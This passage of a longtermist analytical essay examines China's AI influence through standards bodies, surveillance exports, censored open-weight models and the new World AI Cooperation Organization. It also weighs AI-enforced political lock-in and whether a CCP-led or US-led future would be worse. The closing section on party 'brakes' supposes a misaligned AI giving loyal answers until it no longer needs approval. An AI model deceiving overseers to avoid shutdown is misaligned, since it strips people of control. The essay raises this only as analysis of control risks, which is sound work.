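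A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different companies work together, such as the rules that connect a phone to a 5G network. Engineers and officials negotiate most standards in international bodies, including the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A company whose patented technology ends up in a standard can collect royalties from everyone who uses the standard. Standards also settle design choices that later buyers rarely reconsider, such as what information a network records about its users.

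Some analysts think Beijing sees this as a route to world leadership. In *Navigating China's Growing Digital Influence* (2021), a collection of essays, Emily de La Bruyère describes Xi's strategy of making China a "network great power". Under this strategy, China would build much of the world's digital infrastructure and set its standards while keeping its own system relatively closed. This would give China the kind of influence the United States had over the international order after the Second World War. Her evidence comes from speeches by Xi and articles by Chinese officials and academics. This evidence has the opposite weakness to Kang's, because Chinese officials can advance their careers by writing ambitiously about a leader's favourite slogan.

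China's participation in setting international standards has grown. The US-China Business Council found that the number of ISO committees and subcommittees with a Chinese secretariat, which runs the committee's work, rose by 73% between 2011 and 2020, though Germany and the United States still ran more. Chinese companies also submit many proposals, but the number of proposals is a poor measure of influence because some Chinese local governments have paid companies to submit them and other members can vote them down.

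Chinese companies' efforts to shape ITU standards have had varying results. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were helping to write the ITU's facial recognition standards, which many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. That year Huawei also proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic rules that critics said would make it easier for governments to cut off users. Western governments and internet engineers objected, and the ITU did not adopt the proposal.

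Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who described China's diffusion deficit, writes in the same collection as de La Bruyère that the concern about standards is legitimate but easy to exaggerate, because Chinese participation also brings benefits. He recommends that the United States take part more and that the standards bodies strengthen anonymous voting, which would make it harder for Beijing to pressure delegates. These measures are inexpensive and would work against pressure from any government.

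### Infrastructure and surveillance

Chinese companies sell other governments telephone networks, data centres and "safe city" systems, which connect street cameras to police control rooms. Chinese state banks often lend the money. The buyer then needs the supplier for repairs and upgrades, and switching is expensive. The supplier may also be able to see the data. Perhaps most importantly, the police gain a new ability to follow people.

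The political scientist Sheena Greitens found in 2020 that Chinese surveillance and public security systems had reached at least 80 countries. In some places, officials have used them against opponents. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped security officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political rivals, which Huawei denied. But individual cases cannot show whether Chinese technology makes countries less free or whether governments that are already repressive buy more of it.

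For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected records of 1,636 deals in which companies exported AI to 136 countries. They concentrated on facial recognition, where China was the largest exporter, with about 200 deals to America's 130. They compared the countries that bought it from China with those that bought it from the United States, and with those that bought other advanced technologies from China.

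Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese facial recognition. The economists found no such bias in purchases of China's other advanced technology, so a general preference for trading with China probably doesn't explain the difference. Greater demand for AI among autocracies probably doesn't explain it either, because American exports didn't show the same pattern. Something about Chinese surveillance AI in particular seems to appeal to these governments, plausibly because Chinese companies have already developed their products for a government that buys surveillance on an enormous scale.

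Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy cameras from China in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate around the time of the purchases. This is the most worrying result, but it does not show that the cameras caused the deterioration. A president who has decided to crush protests might buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, and would probably have weakened the courts without the cameras. The study is much stronger evidence that China supplies governments that already want to repress people than that it makes governments repressive.

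The internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, quoted in Ding's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, doubt that infrastructure spreads authoritarianism at all. In the early 2010s, the US government's "internet freedom" agenda treated the internet as an unstoppable force for democracy. American technology reached China, Russia and Iran, but their governments learned to censor it. Yoo and Mueller think that people who fear Chinese infrastructure are making the same mistake in reverse. They argue that an internet built for state control should not increase repression by governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism.

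This is a good argument against the idea that a stable democracy will become more like China because it bought Huawei equipment. It is weaker for governments between stable democracy and autocracy, which were a large part of the market that Beraja and his colleagues studied. Their leaders may want to watch every opponent and lack only the means. The comparison with the early internet is also imperfect. A facial recognition system does the same job for any police force that wants it, whereas the internet could topple a dictator only if millions of people chose to use it that way. Chinese infrastructure probably matters most because it helps existing autocrats stay in power longer, and any country's surveillance technology could do the same.

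### Open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models are a newer and faster way to gain influence. Foreign companies can build products on them without sending any data to China. A study by researchers at MIT and the platform Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of the platform's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times while a company with millions of customers may download it once. American companies use Chinese models too, including the search company Perplexity, which has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

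These models are politically censored because Chinese law requires it of AI services offered to the public. Rules issued in 2023 require such services to uphold "core socialist values", and a technical standard published in 2024 explains how companies should check compliance. They need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Because of the second test, companies can't comply by making a model that refuses to discuss politics at all, so they also have to train it to give acceptable answers.

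The training has measurable effects. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, and found that the Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI may be politically biased, but that matters less here because Pan and Xu's academic study supports the same conclusion.

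Developers can remove much of this censorship. Ding notes that Perplexity retrained a version of DeepSeek-R1 to do so and offered it to subscribers. Only the company that owns a closed model can retrain it this way, so users can change the values of an open Chinese model more freely than those of a closed American one. But most people who build on a model have no reason to retrain it on Tiananmen or Taiwan, particularly if they want it to write code. If they distill it into another model, they may also pass on its gaps on these topics.

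The known censorship covers a fairly narrow set of subjects, and a user in Brazil or Kenya may never ask about any of them. A model that subtly favoured obedience to the state across many subjects, or passed such habits on to later models, would be a more serious concern for the long-run future. The tests on Chinese politics cannot show whether this is happening, but open weights at least let outsiders look for it.

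### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most ambitious channel is China's own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai and intended to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the regional communications body RCC, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives.

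Most of WAICO's members are developing countries. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, alongside Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* also includes Nicaragua. The signatories have about three billion people, nearly half of them in China. They include large democracies such as Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa as well as close Chinese partners such as Pakistan and Laos.

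The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign, nor did any member of the European Union. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that in November China became the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve the agreement. The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

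WAICO's relationship with the UN is ambiguous. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals and argues that every nation needs a say. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape how technology is governed outside the UN system. Doshi would expect this, since he thinks China moved from joining other countries' institutions to founding its own. Kang and his co-authors could answer that poorer countries want help with AI and that the United States was not offering them a similar organisation to join.

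WAICO could train its members' officials, help members buy or adapt AI systems, and encourage them to adopt common standards. Since Chinese models are cheap and often open, much of this help would probably lead members to Chinese technology, even if nobody required them to use it. An official who has learned to run a hospital system on Chinese software has a good reason to buy more of it.

The organisation can do very little about the most dangerous AI. Its treaty binds only the countries that join, which leaves out the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no inspections of AI developers and no limits on what they may build. Even a rule that every member obeyed would cover only one country at or near the frontier, China, and the party-state can already regulate Chinese companies on its own.

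WAICO may therefore matter most for how its members vote in other international bodies. The ITU and the UN General Assembly give each country one vote, so Lesotho's vote counts as much as the United States'. If 38 governments meet regularly in Shanghai and agree on positions beforehand, China will have a useful bloc when other bodies write rules for AI. But WAICO's members have often disagreed with Beijing on other subjects, and Brazil or Indonesia would probably want something in return for their votes.

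## How could influence gained this century last for centuries or longer?

Most political influence fades. The Mongols once held about a fifth of the world's land, and very little in modern politics depends on what they wanted. In the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist governments, and most of those governments fell within a decade. Because of this record, many longtermists expect the effects of present politics to "wash out" unless they lead to extinction. If they are right, Chinese influence is a problem for this century and perhaps the next, but not for the long-run future.

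MacAskill's reply in his Forethought essay begins with that exception. People who think political effects wash out usually still want to prevent an AI takeover. But an AI that disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a lasting civilisation, so opposing it means judging that one lasting civilisation is better than another. Someone who makes that judgement has no obvious reason to refuse a similar one about an American or a Chinese hegemon. MacAskill also argues that extinction is less final than it looks. He thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos even if all life on Earth died. These arguments show that the sceptics are inconsistent, but not that political effects last.

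MacAskill, following *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a sharp narrowing of the likely long-run outcomes. Lock-in in this sense allows for continued change. A Chinese or American hegemon might change its form of government many times, and the future could still differ permanently depending on which country became the hegemon.

MacAskill prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. An effect counts if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and the essay does much more to support the other two. An event could settle the shape of the far future without anyone being able to tell whether it was for the better. (Whether a Chinese lock-in would be worse than another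 is a separate question.)

### Ways to make power last

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, could not choose what the next generation believed, and faced rivals and inventions they had not foreseen. Advanced technology might remove each of these limits.

The most important mechanism is an institution that AI enforces. Suppose a government wants a constitution, meaning any set of rules, however complex, to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the rules and to have the goal of enforcing them. It gives this system the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building all police and military robots to obey the rules and defer to the system in disputes. It stores copies in many places so no single attack or accident can destroy them all. Because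 the systems in daily use will learn and change over the centuries, the government also reloads the original from time to time to check that their goals still match the original's. MacAskill says this would be like consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton on what the US Constitution means.

MacAskill describes this first for a hegemon, but it doesn't need one. A single country could do it at home, and the result could be permanent if that country later became a hegemon or kept a stable share of world power. (Two countries might bind each other to a treaty in much the same way.)

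Technology might also let rulers escape death. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime could continue for as long as outsiders left it alone, even if it didn't rule the world. Autocrats have long wanted to extend their lives. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which were probably poisonous, and Kim Il-Sung of North Korea had transfusions of young people's blood. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150.

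A government that could design its population would have less need for force. Most new minds will probably be AIs, whose makers can choose what they want, and parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictatorship that chose its citizens' preferences could do without mass surveillance, because they would sincerely support it. This can work within a single country and doesn't require a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a democracy could end it by giving all its children its present morals.

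People may also gain the ability to change their own beliefs and preferences. A political extremist might make their loyalty to a party permanent, perhaps to impress other members. New members of the CCP already swear never to betray the party, and a future leadership could promote only those who make that commitment irreversible. This doesn't require a hegemon either, but it matters for the long run only if the people who change themselves also keep power for a very long time.

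Outside threats could still cause all four mechanisms to fail. New inventions will upset governments less as there is less left to invent, and better forecasting should prevent many disasters and blunders. The remaining threat is other countries. A hegemon has no rivals to fear, but a country with only a share of world power needs defence to be much easier than attack, and to stay that way. In the past, defence has never kept such an advantage for long, as attackers eventually found ways to overcome both castles and trenches.

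MacAskill thinks space could be different, because star systems may be very hard to conquer. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies. If whoever reached a star system first could claim it, the powers that were strongest when this became possible could keep what they took indefinitely.

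The worry about a shared future depends heavily on this last mechanism. If nobody is a hegemon, China keeps its share only if other powers can't take it or don't want to. But strong defences would protect China's territory better than they would protect the CCP, so China could hold its share permanently even if the party's values didn't last. If the CCP fell in 2200, for example, the next Chinese government would inherit the same star systems.

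### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't need all these technologies at once. MacAskill describes a world government that can be fairly sure of holding power for ten years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", so the point of no return could come well before anyone has the tools for permanent rule.

How long a government is likely to last depends heavily on whether its risk of losing power falls over time. If the risk stays at 10% per decade, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 38,000. If instead each period is twice as long as the one before and carries half the risk, so 10% over the first ten years, 5% over the next 20 and 2.5% over the next 40, the chance that it never loses power is about 81%. If each doubled period still carries a 10% risk, the government is certain to fall eventually,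 but it has a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years. A ruler who wants to last forever therefore has to keep reducing the risk, and faster than one who wants to last only a few thousand years.

Governments might take the early steps for good reasons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if it had unfolded ten times as fast. A government facing such rapid change might introduce close surveillance for fear of cheap biological weapons, and have little time to consider how to end it later.

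MacAskill gives the founders of the United States as a possible example of escape velocity. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with many changes, for more than two centuries. If the country builds superintelligence first and uses AI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked.

### Evidence from Chinese policing

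Researchers can test whether AI already makes an autocracy harder to challenge, though not whether it could make one permanent. The best study is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), by the four economists who also traced exports of surveillance technology. *AI-tocracy* combined almost three million Chinese government contracts with news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in local police purchases of facial recognition over the next three months.

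That makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the places that buy the most of it are also the ones with the most unrest. To address this, the economists had an algorithm pick the combinations of 18 weather measures, including rain, thunder and wind speed, that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then tested if weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition.

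One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result is not simply due to better-run or more modern local governments. The evidence is not overwhelming, though, because police forces did not acquire the technology at random and the basic result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, or 5% when the economists control for local population.

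Two other results matter more for the long run. Police forces hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small early sign of what Amodei feared, that AI would let autocrats rely on far fewer people to carry out their orders. The study also found that companies produced almost 50% more software in the two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, and that their chance of starting to export tripled. Police spending on repression therefore helped to fund better AI, some of which the police could buy.

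This evidence concerns small local incidents over a few years, none of which threatened the party's hold on power. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI. The study is good evidence that AI modestly weakens one threat to autocrats, resistance from below.

### Why regimes have ended

Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists three things that have ended totalitarian regimes: war, resistance and succession. War ended Nazi rule after 12 years and Khmer Rouge rule after four, but it is unlikely to end the CCP's because China has nuclear weapons. The party has ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet Communists did. The most likely source of change is probably Xi's successor.

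Successors have often changed course. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in a post for Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Mao had chosen a different successor, Hua Guofeng, who promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided, but Deng pushed him aside within a few years. Francisco Franco groomed Juan Carlos to continue his dictatorship in Spain, but the new king helped replace it with a democracy within three years of Franco's death. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's son ended martial law in 1987, and voters chose their president directly for the first time in 1996.

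Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. The record suggests a bit of both. Hitler might have won his war, so the fall of his regime was partly an accident. But every ruler dies, and none has found a way to bind the next one. AI might remove that limit, so the past is a much weaker guide to regimes that have the technology than to those that don't. Successors have also tightened control as well as loosened it. Xi, for example, reversed some of Deng's loosening without foreign pressure.

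Communist rule in China probably survived because the party changed so much. An AI that had enforced Mao's policies after 1976 would have kept the country poor, and other countries would have left it far behind. A party that locks in its policies may lose its share of world power. So a durable lock-in would have to make something more basic permanent, such as the rule that nobody may compete with the party, and let everything else change.

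### Obedient AI, willing rulers and Hanson's doubts

Lock-in also requires AI that reliably obeys the party. If the party cannot prevent misalignment, the system it trusts to guard its rule might pursue other goals, or serve a faction that had secretly trained it. Keeping perfect copies does not solve this, because an AI preserved from 2045 would face questions its makers never imagined when judging a successor in 2400, and it might be easy to fool. MacAskill's comparison with Madison and Hamilton unintentionally illustrates the problem, since two people from the eighteenth century would be poor judges of most modern law.

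Rulers also have to want permanence, and MacAskill gives plenty of evidence that they often do. Pope Innocent III, for example, launched a crusade in 1209 to destroy the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 there were none left in Europe. But rulers who want to keep power may not want to bind themselves, and a system that enforced a constitution against everyone would also restrain the person who set it up. Xi removed the term limits on his presidency in 2018, and he presumably would not have wanted a system that prevented this. However, a leader who keeps the right to rewrite the rules passes it on to the next leader, who could change them again. An immortal ruler could avoid this problem, but might still change their mind after centuries in power.

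The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values can be frozen. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of an earlier MacAskill book, he points out that companies, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software can be copied forever, but it decays as people modify it and the systems around it change. Immortality doesn't lead to a takeover either, since immortal beings could keep competing with each other. Hanson thinks lasting control would arise only if a single AI suddenly outgrew the rest of the world, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for ages would meet competition from aliens in about a billion years.

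Hanson's point about decay counts heavily against the idea that a detailed ideology could survive unchanged. It counts less against lock-in as Finnveden and his co-authors define it, which needs only a narrower range of outcomes. Nations change their values, but they rarely give up territory as a result. Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeoff were also easier to accept in August 2022, before ChatGPT, than they are now. A country that wants to keep only its own share doesn't need a takeoff, as long as its defences hold. Even so, Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" essays helped to spread the idea of lock-in, called it one of the essays' weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he described his own treatment of it as hand-wavy.

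MacAskill's book recommended a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice, with limits on competition between cultures in the meantime. Hanson's other worry, set out in Overcoming Bias, is that any authority strong enough to impose those limits would itself be the most likely cause of lock-in. Caplan similarly warns in Econlib (2008) that fear of global catastrophe could lead countries to form a world government that then turned totalitarian. Any proposal for a global body to stop the party-state from entrenching itself should address this risk.

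### How likely is lock-in?

Published estimates vary widely, partly because they are about different events. In the same Econlib post, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. Clare puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. According to Althaus, a researcher who commented on the article, the exact figure for indefinite control of the whole world was about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, the forum version of Clare's article, gives an attempt to become an eternal dictator a 5% chance of success, even if the technology makes it possible. The estimate is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist.

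That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will conquer the world, but it is much less relevant to what a nuclear power does inside its own borders. Clare himself says a regime entrenched in one great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Althaus thinks a totalitarian regime is considerably more likely to control a significant fraction of the future than all of it.

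MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, would fall by only 18%, so he expects most of what matters to be still undecided in 2100. He does not derive the estimate from anything, and it covers every kind of lock-in, good and bad.

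The most useful estimate for China assumes a favourable scenario in which no hegemon emerges. There is perhaps a 60% chance that China will have AI this century that can enforce rules reliably. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100 when MacAskill wrote, but reliable obedience is a harder requirement. If China has such AI, there might be a 50% chance that its leaders try to make party rule permanent, since rulers like power and dislike being bound. The attempt might have a 35% chance of surviving several centuries of successors, rivals and mistakes. This is much higher than Clare's 5% because the party would have to hold only its own territory. Multiplying these gives about a 10% chance that party rule lasts for centuries in this way. Each number is a guess, and anything from 3% to 25% is defensible. China is considerably more likely to keep a large share of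 the future under governments very different from the present one.

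## Would a future led by the Chinese Communist Party be worse than the alternatives?

Centuries of CCP rule would be a loss only if something better would have replaced it. Most people in democracies assume something better would have, and point to the party's prisons and censors. The most careful longtermist argument for this conclusion relies little on them. According to that argument, people living permanently under the CCP might do fairly well, and the main loss would be the better future they never reach.

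### A decent future and a great one

In the argument's scenario, China comes to dominate AI and, through it, the settlement of space. The argument is roughly utilitarian, so what matters is the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, nearly all of whom would live in the far future.

On this view, the usual complaints about the party matter less. Persecution of minorities would affect a tiny share of the future population, because the party would either have assimilated the minorities or left them out when it settled space and created digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). Censorship and policing might ease. Governments repress people largely because they fear losing power, and a government with superintelligence would have little to fear from protests or critical articles. It could use tiny drones to stop the occasional violent rebel and leave everyone else alone. Central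 planning might also work better, since superintelligence could process far more information than human planners and avoid blunders like Mao's Great Leap Forward.

A future led by the Chinese Communist Party would lack moral progress. Over the past few centuries, many people came to care about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and according to this argument, open societies were responsible for most of that change. If the best futures depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet, a society in which a few party leaders hold all the power is less likely to find those ideas or act on them. A future with trillions of digital minds could go very badly if nobody is allowed to question how their owners treat them.

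This loss could outweigh everything else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a decent future is worth 1 and the best possible future 1,000. If an open society is one percentage point more likely than one led by the party to reach the best future, that advantage is worth about 10, ten times the value of the decent future. But if the best future is only three times as good as the decent one, the same percentage point is worth 0.02, and differences in ordinary welfare matter more.

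### Repression now

The party's repression is at its worst in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. From 2017 the authorities held Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps without trial, a million or more by common estimates. Beijing called the camps vocational training centres and said in 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It also cited official figures showing that Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019, while officials enforced birth limits much more harshly. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the rivalry with China, describes how security agencies there use facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage.

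Elsewhere the repression is milder but affects everyone. The government blocks Wikipedia and most large foreign social networks. In Hong Kong, police arrested more than 10,000 people over the 2019 protests, and a national security law has since ended organised opposition.

People who think everyone has rights that no amount of welfare can outweigh, and people who value democracy or cultural diversity for its own sake, will refuse to discount any of this. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. By that standard, a relaxed dictatorship with superintelligence would leave its subjects as unfree as a harsh one.

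The discount is also weak on utilitarian grounds. It implies that a government's persecution of a minority matters less if the government wipes the minority out. The party's treatment of people who cannot resist is also some evidence of how it would treat digital minds, which probably could not resist either. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the destructive ideologies of the past two centuries, argues more generally that deliberate harm is the best guide to what powerful people want for its own sake, and that those wants will matter more as technology removes other obstacles.

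There is very little evidence that total security would make the party tolerant. One could argue that it acted in Xinjiang out of fear of separatism and terrorism, and that this fear would go away once it was completely secure. But the party faced no serious threat to its rule when it built the detention camps there, and under Xi, China has become more repressive as it has grown richer and stronger.

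### How much moral progress would the party prevent?

Chinese academics can discuss animal welfare, the dangers of AI and probably the rights of digital minds, but the party doesn't let them argue in public that it should share power or that it is wronging the Uyghurs. A new moral idea could therefore spread in China as long as it didn't threaten the party's interests. But much of the moral progress of the past 250 years came from ideas about who deserves a say, and the party would usually have reason to suppress ideas of that kind.

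The history of moral progress is less one-sided than the longtermist argument implies. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught in the fifth century BC that people should care about everyone impartially and judge policies by their benefits, more than 2,000 years before the English utilitarians. The Communists banned concubinage and arranged marriage within a year of taking power. Americans can debate freely, yet they still raise billions of animals a year in factory farms. An open society probably makes moral progress more likely, but nobody knows by how much, and the longtermist calculation depends on the size of that effect.

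### America as the alternative

Democracies have a far better historical record on mass violence than other regimes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. It treats today's China as authoritarian, with a ruling party that has replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy. It estimates that perhaps 5–25% of party members are true believers, and argues that the party lacks the religious fanaticism that may pose some of the worst future risks. The worry is that an authoritarian government can become totalitarian by strengthening the means of control it already has, whereas a democracy would first have to dismantle its courts, elections and free press.

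These percentages make democracies look somewhat better than they should, because democracies governed only a small part of humanity for most of the period, and a count by regime can miss killings that a democracy encouraged but did not carry out. In the EA Forum discussion of the essay *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist raised the massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and one million people with American encouragement and intelligence support. One co-author agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but argued that democracies commit such crimes by breaking their own rules in secret, and that a free press, courts and elections help them correct themselves afterwards. This difference between the systems is real, but it did not protect the Indonesian victims, who had no vote in the United States.

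Most of humanity would be non-citizens whether China or America led. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. One commenter replied that Americans can change their government every four years, so they would have a few chances to change direction while AI was transforming the economy, and China might have none. Another thought China would share the wealth more fairly, because American productivity has grown for 50 years while workers' wages stagnated. But Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry rather than households, so it is hard to predict that the party would be more generous.

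American voters will have these chances only if elections survive. As superintelligence approached, the US government might take over the leading AI companies, much as it ran the development of the atomic bomb, and the president could then use the technology to stay in office. Company insiders could also seize power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the danger of an AI-enabled coup may be especially high in the United States, because a few companies there have the most advanced systems.

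Democracy might also erode without a coup, because governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could replace them in all of these roles. Groups within Western countries might also break away and use AI to run isolated communities or space colonies under their own rules, some of which could be cruel. These risks make the alternative to party rule worse and so reduce the difference between the two.

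Comparing an American future to a Chinese one is also of limited practical use, because hardly anyone gets to choose between them. Another reply to the LessWrong post suggests a more realistic choice, in which America already has AGI and China gets it either 6–12 months or 3–6 months later. A policy that gains a few months captures only a small part of the difference between the two regimes, however large that difference is.

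### Who wants to punish people forever?

Some people lean towards China because they worry that a fanatical believer with superintelligence might try to build the hell that scripture describes. Belief in eternal punishment is much more common in the West than in China, and the CCP is officially atheist.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how many would want evil people to suffer forever. It kept only 1,084 of them, after removing people who failed attention checks, said they had answered dishonestly, gave invalid birth years or gave percentages that did not add up. Its main measure counted people who agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever, who chose "forever" when asked separately how long the worst people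 should feel unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of people met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Across similar questions, one of the researchers puts the share at about 16–19% in China and 10–14% in the United States. Taken at face value, these figures count against the religious argument for preferring China. China, where most people are not religious, had a higher share than the United States, and mostly Muslim Pakistan had about the same share as mostly secular Britain.

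People dispute whether to take these survey results at face value. A reader found a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. The researchers explained that this table included people they had filtered out, and that without those people, a quarter said at least 10%. The reader replied that such a large change suggests many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, so those who passed the filters may be less reliable too. The researchers said the main results held even with the excluded people included.

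Random clicking cannot explain the results. Someone who answered at random would meet all three conditions only about 4% of the time, mainly because "forever" was the last of 11 options. But someone who tends to agree with statements and pick the end of every scale could meet them without meaning any of it, and such habits vary between countries. The translations may also have differed in meaning, and the samples are small. If the researchers had kept about 180 people from each country, a gap of five percentage points between China and the United States would not be statistically significant.

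Even a perfect survey of the Chinese public would be weak evidence about the party, because its leaders are not typical Chinese adults and don't have to follow public opinion. The survey results are a better argument against giving anyone absolute power than against giving it to China in particular.

### Would the party stop a dangerous AI?

A regime's values matter only if people stay in control of AI, and some critics of the party think its desire for control, which they consider its worst trait, might help with that. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's elite, said in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the party fears someone, inside or outside China, will use AI to undermine its authority, so it wants to be able to stop everything if necessary. He cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and technology,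 which he summarized as saying that China can't go all out on AI without developing the brakes at the same time. Shih expects the party to put people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, ready to stop it, and is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut it down.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. An AI that sought power would be a rival to the party, which has long experience of removing rivals. An American government might be reluctant to overrule a private company until the public demanded it.

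But the brakes Shih describes are mainly for censorship. When Patel asked what would make officials shut AI down, Shih's example was AI spreading material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could control it. Officials would easily notice that, but a misaligned AI might give them perfectly loyal answers until it no longer needed their approval. Shih also says that Xi badly wants to beat the United States, and that nobody in the policy groups Xi chairs would dare to disagree with him. If Xi wanted to continue, the officials able to shut AI down probably would not do so. The party might also find AI so useful for enforcing loyalty that it became reluctant to shut it down.

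### Chinese rules in 2026

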